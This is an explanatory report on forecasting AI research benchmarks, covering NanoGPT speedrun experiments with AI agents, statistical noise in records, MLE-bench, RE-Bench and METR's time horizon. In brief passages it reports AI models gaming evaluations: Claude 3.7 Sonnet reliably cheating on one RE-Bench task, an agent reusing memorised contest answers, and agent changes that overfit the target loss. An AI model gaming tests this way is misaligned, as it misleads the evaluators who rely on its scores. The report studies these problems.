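If people had cut a time from 100 seconds to 90 and an agent cut it to 98, the agent would score 0.2. The researchers tested four models available in early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They combined each model with five ways of organising the search and six levels of hint, and repeated everything three times, for a total of 6,840 runs averaging about ten hours each. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. The hints ranged from pseudocode to a short paper describing the improvement. They raised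 the scores, but later records were still harder to reproduce.

The simplest search method in that test had the model write 20 independent solutions and kept the best one. At that time, it generally did at least as well as methods that built each solution on earlier ones.

Intology, the company behind Locus, built a longer test, *NanoGPT-Bench*. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100s, with no internet access, and Intology compares their gains with five months of human progress. Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered 9.3% of that progress. They used most of their computing to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but tended to avoid implementing them.

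Agents may also remember the answers in such tests. METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but discarded those runs as evidence after Claude Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and used a technique from record 14. Memory would raise an agent's score, so it cannot explain the low scores in these two tests, but it makes high scores from old starting points hard to interpret.

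### Ten thousand runs, and then 153

Prime Intellect's agents worked on a separate track of the contest, in which contestants may change only the optimizer (the method of updating the model's weights) and related settings, not the model's architecture or the data. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cut the best result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, in about 10,000 runs. The work used about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, and staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

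The agents relied heavily on human ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check in one session, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The best results used methods that other contestants had recently published. Claude found Contra-Muon, one of the most useful of these methods, mainly because staff had restarted it and it checked the new submissions when it resumed. This fits Cunningham and Shetty's point that each human discovery gives agents more to do.

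By August the best human claim, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then ran 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and had to find every improvement themselves. These are some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Experiments | Share of gap to 2,600 closed |
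|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 427 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 185 | 8% |

Fable 5 did much better than the May agents, which could see the human submissions. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May and a worse 3,234 when it worked alone in August. The missing submissions can't explain the whole difference, because it had only about a day in August.

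The number of attempts predicted the result poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but finished 122 steps behind it. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, and differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes no longer helped, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together.

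This only partly matches what the apple-picking model predicts. Fable 5 cut 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day, but it had not reached a plateau. The share of improvements within an agent's reach also seems to have grown quickly, at least for ideas close to published ones.

### What $10,000 bought at the frontier

Improving a current record is harder than matching it from a baseline. In July 2026 METR published runs by six models that started from record 78. None of the models showed knowledge of later records when asked. METR gave each agent 32 H100s and spent up to $10,000 on it over five days, including compute. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1% for human work, $10,000 would have brought about 4%.

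The expenditure horizons were zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. They depend strongly on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The $14,400 figure also exceeds what METR spent, so it depends on extrapolating the agent's curve. The validated speedups are firmer because they don't depend on an hourly wage. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments took 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but doubts that a better set-up would have raised the largest speedup much.

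The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to merge into the official code. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text, which saved about 0.4%.

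METR describes the agents' curves as L-shaped, in line with the apple-picking model. But it also found that the newer models' gains kept rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. That is a roughly constant gain for each doubling of the budget. Independent draws from a Gumbel distribution would give the same pattern, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart at budgets up to $10,000. A much larger budget would help distinguish them, as would a second agent that started where the first had stopped, since under the apple-picking model the second agent would find almost nothing.

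### Records made of noise

METR's raw logs also showed progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but when METR measured the models' final code again, it was no faster than the starting code.

Training time and loss vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best score tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose that none of its changes has any effect and that the noise is normal. The best score will still beat the true value, by an amount that grows slowly with the number of versions:

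| Versions tried | Expected lead of the best score over the truth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 650 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions in METR's test. If each score had a standard deviation of 0.5% (an invented figure), the best of 650 versions with no real improvement would appear about 1.6% faster, a larger gain than METR could validate for any model. Averaging eight runs per version would reduce the false gain to about 0.55%.

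By the 1/*n* rule, 650 useless versions would still produce about seven records, each usually beating the last by a smaller margin. A forecaster could fit a levelling-off curve to these records and find a plausible limit, although nothing had really improved.

Cunningham and Shetty describe a possible case. In March 2026 an agent set up by Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training code and kept about 20, which together improved it by about 11%. Karpathy checked the changes and said they were real. But some changed the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, and any gain from a new seed comes from luck rather than a better method.

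Testing each version for significance does not solve the problem. If an agent tested 650 versions whose true loss was exactly at the limit, six or seven would pass by luck at the contest's significance level of 0.01. In August Prime Intellect used a stricter test, which such a version would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. An agent had to run its code eight times, on seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. This margin implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The contest had accepted the baseline code at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule the same code needed 3,290. The 40 extra steps equal two thirds of the improvement from 10,000 runs in May.

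The best remedy is to measure the winners again, because new runs are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. METR re-ran each solution that claimed progress, and the top three for each $500 spent, at least 40 times. Choosing the best of the new averages brings back a little of the bias, which would be about 0.2% with 60 solutions and the same hypothetical noise.

Some agents dealt with noise themselves. Prime Intellect deliberately did not tell them that the same code gives slightly different losses even on the same seed, but agents discovered this in 42 of about 100 runs. Since this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, an agent can compare two versions on one seed and see differences that would otherwise take many more training runs to detect. In another 20 or so runs, agents measured the ordinary noise but did not discover the same-seed variation. The runs in which agents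 measured noise were concentrated near the top of the results.

Noise also affects comparisons between agents. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect also launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. If the results are roughly normal, the best of three runs is about 40 steps better than the average run, so the table overstates the typical performance of every model that got several tries.

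*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which 16 agents try to speed up 32 programs, found a similar spread among newer models. Rescoring the same programs moved an agent's result by about 1.5 points. Independent runs varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. One run per agent is therefore not enough to rank agents a few points apart.

### An endpoint for agents

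Agents' logs include the near misses that extreme value theory needs and that data from human contests lack. Prime Intellect released the logs of about 10,000 runs from its May experiment, including those that failed. Neither METR nor Prime Intellect uses its data to estimate an endpoint.

Applying the method directly to one agent's log would break the method's assumptions. An agent usually starts each experiment from its best version so far, so the distribution of results shifts as the agent works, and hundreds of results may depend on one early choice. GPT-5.5's 650 versions were mostly different combinations of a few settings, so they are no more independent than thirty results by one weightlifting champion.

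Noise would also produce a misleading limit. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but around the threshold for its top 5% the tail closely resembles one with an extreme value index of about −0.2, which ends about four standard deviations above the mean. A statistician given the scores of 650 useless versions could therefore find an index close to the one Einmahl and He found for sprinters, and report a finite limit even though the scores differed only by chance.

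Counting each complete run as a single draw would avoid most of these problems, provided that the runs used the same model, starting code and budget, and that someone remeasured each final result. But there are too few such runs. Prime Intellect's 153 runs cover 18 models, or eight or nine runs per model. Even if all 153 were pooled, the top 5% would contain only seven or eight results, compared with 1,262 in Einmahl and He's top 5%. At METR's price of $10,000 per run, 200 runs would cost $2 million, eight times the $250,000 at which METR values all the human work on the contest up to April 2026.

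Short attempts would take less compute. The 20 separate solutions per run in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* are close to independent draws from one starting point, and a developer could generate thousands of them. An endpoint estimated from them would apply only to single attempts. This limit mattered little when building on earlier results brought no advantage, but Fable 5 made half of its improvement after the first day, by refining what it had already found.

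A well-estimated endpoint would be the best result one model could reach with a given budget and set-up, however often a developer repeated the run. It corresponds to the plateau in the apple-picking model, and it would help a developer decide whether to pay for more runs or wait for a better model. A stronger agent or a new human idea could pass it, so it would not be the limit of the contest. For example, an endpoint estimated from the May logs would have described GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 working with the human submissions of that time. By August the best human claim was 11% below their record of 2,930 steps, and Fable 5 had beaten it by 7% without internet access.

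## Agent benchmarks with fixed tasks

A fixed list of tasks can set a maximum score in advance, leaving only the date to forecast. No agent can win medals in more than 100% of MLE-bench's competitions, whereas nobody knows how quickly the NanoGPT model could be trained. Faulty tasks still leave some doubt about the highest achievable score. RE-Bench is harder to forecast because its scores can exceed the human reference, so forecasters have to choose a saturation point themselves.

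### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. An agent gets a description of the competition and a dataset, trains models and submits predictions. Kaggle keeps its test answers private, so OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, split the public training data into new training and test sets. The benchmark ranks the agent's result against the human leaderboard.

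The main score is the share of competitions in which an agent earns at least a bronze medal. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams took part, in the top 100 when 250 to 999 did, and in the top 10% in larger contests. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, the agents' medal rates are not comparable with those of human contestants. Kaggle gives no medals in some kinds of competition, but OpenAI counts them in all 75.

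*The FM Agent* (2025) reports 22 low-difficulty tasks, 38 medium and 15 high. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), low means less than two hours of work for a person and high means more than ten.

OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, the project's code page, has a leaderboard with 26 dated results. Twelve of them set a new best score without using leaked answers:

| Date | Agent | Main model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
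| 8 October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| 28 July 2025 | Neo | undisclosed | 34.2% |
| 12 September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% |
| 6 October 2025 | Operand | GPT-5 | 39.6% |
| 10 October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| 10 November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% |
| 7 December 2025 | Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% |
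| 16 December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% |
| 27 December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |
| 5 January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |

The leaderboard's last entry, from 14 February 2026, equals the record in half the running time. An agent called Disarray reached the highest score of all, 77.8%, on 3 February, but its developers noted that it used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal answers. Even if Disarray won its medals in all four only because of the leaks, its score without those medals would be about 72%, so it was probably still the best agent.

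Much of the progress came from the software around the model. Famou-Agent gained 16 points in eleven weeks with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24. OpenAI recommends 24 hours on one modest graphics chip but does not require it, and Neo's agent had 36 hours. An athletics federation would treat runs under such different conditions as separate events.

### A straight line in log-odds

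Forecasters usually fit a bounded score with the logistic curve that Nevill and Whyte used for running records, except that the top of the curve is given instead of estimated. If *c* is the ceiling and *s* the score, the curve becomes a straight line in time *t*:

ln(*s* / (*c* − *s*)) = *a* + *b* · *t*

With a ceiling of 100%, the left side is the log-odds of the score. Two scores from different dates determine the line, which can then be extended to forecast later scores.

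The records of 8 October 2024 (17.12%) and 15 May 2025 (31.6%) were set 219 days apart. With a ceiling of 100%, their log-odds are ln(0.1712/0.8288) = −1.577 and ln(0.316/0.684) = −0.772, a rise of 0.805, or 0.00368 a day. A score of 90% has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.197, which is 2.969 above the second record. At the same pace, that rise takes 808 days, so the forecast date for 90% is 1 August 2027.

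That date is still in the future, but the line can be checked at earlier dates. For 5 January 2026 it gives 52.3%, nine points below the actual record of 61.3%, which the line doesn't reach until April 2026. A forecast of no change would have been thirty points too low.

The predicted date of reaching 90% is much less stable than the predicted score a few months ahead. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of records from the same list.

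| First reading | Second reading | Rise in log-odds per year | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | 14 May 2025 | 0.56 | July 2031 |
| 8 October 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 1.34 | August 2027 |
| 15 May 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 0.66 | November 2029 |
| 12 September 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 3.23 | July 2026 |
| 8 October 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 1.64 | January 2027 |

In the first two rows, a line drawn on 14 May 2025 gives a forecast of 2031, while one drawn a day later, with that day's new entry included, gives 2027. The pace then halved over the summer and rose nearly fivefold in the autumn. The fourth forecast appears to have failed, since no entry had reached 90% by July 2026, although nobody had added an entry to the leaderboard since February.

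A list with easy and hard tasks also doesn't saturate all at once. Between October 2024 and January 2026, the record-holder's score rose from 36% to 80% on the low-difficulty competitions, from 8% to 59% on the medium ones and from 12% to 40% on the high ones. Extending a separate line for each group gives an overall score of 90% in January 2027, the same date as in the last row of the table. Agents would then win medals in about 96% of the low-difficulty competitions but only 73% of the high-difficulty ones, which would take another year to reach 90%. During that year, the benchmark would in effect measure progress only on the 15 high-difficulty competitions.

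### Ceilings below 100%

MLE-bench's practical ceiling may be lower than its official one. OpenAI lists known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions. Four leak answers, which pushes scores up, but the problems in the other seven may hold scores down. Four of those seven have errors in their data, such as test molecules missing from a file that should describe them. In the other three, the top and median human scores are almost equal, so a tiny difference separates a medal from a middling result.

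Suppose that some of these faults made a medal impossible. The forecast from October 2024 and 15 May 2025 then changes as follows:

| Competitions nobody can win | Ceiling | Forecast for 5 January 2026 | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 52.3% | August 2027 |
| 4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | January 2028 |
| 7 | 90.7% | 51.4% | May 2029 |
| 11 or 12 | 85% | 50.7% | never |

The forecasts for January 2026 differ by at most two points, but the predicted saturation dates differ by years. Marathon curves likewise gave similar predictions for the next few years but different limits. The disagreement here is smaller and easier to settle, because someone can inspect the 75 competitions and count the broken ones.

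People have tried to estimate the ceiling for scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, which gives a lower bound on the ceiling because those problems are solvable.

Other benchmarks have had less scrutiny. Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

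### RE-Bench and its movable top

METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or speeding up a GPU program. Each task comes with working code, which the agent improves as much as it can. Because the tasks are measured in different units, METR rescales each result so that the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the average across tasks.

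The reference is hard for people to match. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. About one human attempt in ten scored above 1.22.

The scale has no official maximum, but scores are physically limited because a program can only run so fast. Epoch AI lists estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks that range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of estimated ranges and got 1.67. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average, and required that the agent cost no more than a person.

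The published history of the normalised score is short, and its entries are not strictly comparable.

| Date | Best score | System | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.61 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| April 2025 | about 0.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | five tasks, best of several runs |
| November 2025 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro | a different five tasks, 32 hours in total |

Lifland and Jurkovic left out two tasks. Models could succeed at one, the Scaling Law Experiment, by luck, which matters when the forecaster keeps the best of several runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also used five tasks, but it left out two different ones because they needed internet access, so the two sets share only three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled earlier Gemini scores on some tasks, including the Scaling Law Experiment, where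 Google guarded against luck by averaging the runs instead of taking the best.

Dropping tasks also changes the maximum score. The average of Epoch AI's maxima ranges from 1.54 to 2.03 depending on which two tasks are missing, so a score of 1.5 could be between about 74% and 97% of the maximum.

METR's logs also give the share of attempts that pass a threshold on each task. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* data, the rates are 44% for Grok 4, 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the two Opus models about two and a half months apart. The increase between them is 3.1 in log-odds, which would take more than two years at the pace of MLE-bench's first seven months. Pass rates do not convert into normalised scores, so the 97% does not show that any model reached 1.5. But as a pass-or-fail test, RE-Bench can hardly measure any improvement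 over Opus 4.6.

### Forecasting RE-Bench

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast was part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. They tried to predict when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods estimated when RE-Bench would saturate, then added the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder.

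They fitted a logistic curve to the best scores so far, with a lower limit of 0. The upper limit was unknown, so they drew it from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve crossed 1.5 in 2026, and moving the upper limit by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year. Jurkovic's own 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to the start of 2031. They expected the curve to be slightly too fast, since there had been no new record in the first three months of 2025.

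Their mean for the top, 2.0, is well above both estimates of what the tasks allow, but the difference moves the projected date by only a few months. A line through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 in mid-November 2025 reaches 1.5 in July 2026 if the top is 2.0, around the end of August if it is 1.82, and in November if it is 1.67. All three dates fall within the forecast year, although the 0.61 and 1.13 readings come from different sets of tasks.

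Lifland and Jurkovic also mentioned a competing forecast that the RE-Bench score would not reach 1 until 2027, and thought it too conservative. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 more than a year before then.

The blogger titotal criticized the method two months after publication, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was that the top of the RE-Bench curve was a guess. The forecasters agreed, but thought that fitting a curve with a guessed top was better than fitting none. Their saturation dates for RE-Bench also conflicted with what their other method implied for the same period, which was based on the length of tasks that AI can complete. They conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model at all.

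*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticisms and thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes. The next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

The RE-Bench curve held up better than the forecast built on it, in which saturation was only the first step. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what an agent with a score of 1.5 would still lack, including the ability to handle large codebases, work without ready-made feedback and run several projects at once. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's to about 33. The largest part, 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic, came from the trend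 in METR's time horizon. They had less data for most of the other gaps and estimated them much less rigorously.

### A survey with known outcomes

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. Besides RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the survey covered Cybench (cybersecurity competitions), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 results. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after its release, so some respondents seem to have started from lower figures.

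| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while the no-change baseline missed by 30. Athletics forecasters rarely beat such a baseline by much. The survey's only weak result against the baseline was on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was off by 7 points and the baseline by 9.

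Respondents had expected scores to climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve and saturate near 90%, but the score stopped at 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain the shortfall, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. On Cybench, many respondents did not extend the existing trend, and some thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

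Over the year, the log-odds rose by 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.8 on FrontierMath and 2.1 on both Cybench and OSWorld, so no single pace would have worked for all four. Even a forecaster who knew each ceiling exactly would have needed a separate pace for each benchmark, and most of the benchmarks had only a year or two of scores to estimate it from.

Some of the RE-Bench forecasts were higher than the estimated maximum score of 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered a maximum, an error that a fixed list of tasks should prevent.

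### Why the athletics methods fit badly

Extreme value theory is of almost no use for MLE-bench. It estimates an unknown limit, and MLE-bench's limit is known from its rules. The theory could in principle estimate the practical ceiling, but the leaderboard has 26 results, so the top 5%, the share Einmahl and He used for sprinters, would be one agent. The results are also not independent, because seven of the ten best entries that did not use leaks run mainly on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A limit estimated from them would mostly reflect Google's models of late 2025.

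Regime breaks also come far more often in AI than in sport. Marathon runners had one large change of equipment in a decade, which forecasters could model with its own term. AI developers release new models every few months, and the change can be as large as the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench. The pace may change as well. According to METR's assessment at Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). MLE-bench's log-odds sped up at about the same time, though mostly because of other companies' models. A line fitted before that autumn would have had the wrong slope for both.

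### Retirement before the ceiling

Marathon runners can take a century to approach a limit because the distance stays the same, but AI benchmark maintainers tend to change or replace their tests long before scores reach the maximum.

OpenAI has postponed its repairs to MLE-bench to avoid invalidating existing results. It plans to release the repairs together as a second version and archive the current leaderboard. The forecast of August 2027 may therefore never be tested. The old series would end at 61% or 78%, depending on whether Disarray counts, and the new one would use a different set of tasks.

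By one measure, the current version had stopped separating the leading agents by January 2026. The best agent without leaks scored 61.3% and the fifth-best 50.7%, but with 75 tasks, the simplest form of Akhtar and colleagues' test requires a gap of about 16 points to separate two such scores. They would call this stagnation, because the benchmark was still far from its ceiling. The test is somewhat too strict here because it ignores that all the agents attempted the same competitions.

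Google retired its older cybersecurity tests because they "add little signal" beyond a newer one. It expected the newer test to become too easy soon, so it built a harder version. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version and none of the 13 in the second. Joining the two sets of results into one series would make the change of test look like a collapse in performance.

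In November 2025, Google was still using RE-Bench as an early warning that its models might automate AI research. Gemini 3 Pro scored "substantially below" the alert threshold, although its average was already above the human reference score of 1, so the threshold must be well above 1. Google reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a low score makes it unlikely that a model is speeding up the field, but a high score would not settle whether it is. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says Google reported gains in machine-learning research for the successor model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged it too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

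METR introduced an enlarged set of tasks and within weeks described it as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that, for the next set, two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before counting the work of writing the tasks. Agents may become good enough to saturate the new benchmark in the months it takes to build.

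### Passing the test and doing the job

Saturation of an AI R&D benchmark would matter most if it meant that agents could do AI research. Epoch AI argues that saturating RE-Bench would not show this, because its tasks are unusually clean, with quick feedback and little need to handle several things at once. Researchers at a company, by contrast, work in parallel on millions of lines of code.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from daily work at their employer, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standard they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The researchers say benchmark scores are higher than results on real work because designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead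 of people and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models for the test.

Kinniment and colleagues found a similar gap in work closer to AI research when they asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models largely on tasks whose results a computer can check, and judging whether an evaluation is worth running is not such a task. A computer can check the results of every task in MLE-bench and RE-Bench, so both benchmarks can saturate while models remain poor at this judgement.

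*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models a month after the first Epoch test. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main finding. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%.

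## Task length, a measure with no ceiling

Unlike MLE-bench, METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so forecasters have mostly argued about the shape of its growth.

### From task results to a horizon

METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals, typically about four per task, to attempt the tasks and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead.

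The AI agent then attempts every task six times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. RE-Bench tasks have continuous scores, so METR sets a pass mark for each, the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

*t* is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

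Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, as 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, and the curve then gives the model a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

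METR fits this logistic curve across task length for a single model. To estimate the trend over time, it then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The S-curve that critics propose is also logistic, but it would replace this straight line.

The first curve is an average over tasks that differ a lot. For example, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

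### From one hour to 27

The table lists the models that set a new best horizon from early 2025 to early 2026. METR measured some of them on two versions of its task suite, the original and the enlarged one that *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced.

| Released | Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite | 95% interval, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 h | 1.0 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
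| April 2025 | o3 | 1.6 h | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1.8 h | | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 h | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 h | | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 h | 5.3 h | 2.8–12 h |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a third set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

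METR's estimates of the doubling time have mostly become shorter. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gave seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024. In January 2026, the estimates on the enlarged suite were 131 days since the start of 2023 and 89 days since the start of 2024. The November 2026 estimate is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is longer than 89 days, but it is not evidence of a slowdown, because it lies inside the 107-to-161-day interval for the trend since 2023 and METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

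Doubling times estimated over short periods are also unreliable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025.

### The S-curve argument

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau just as well as exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

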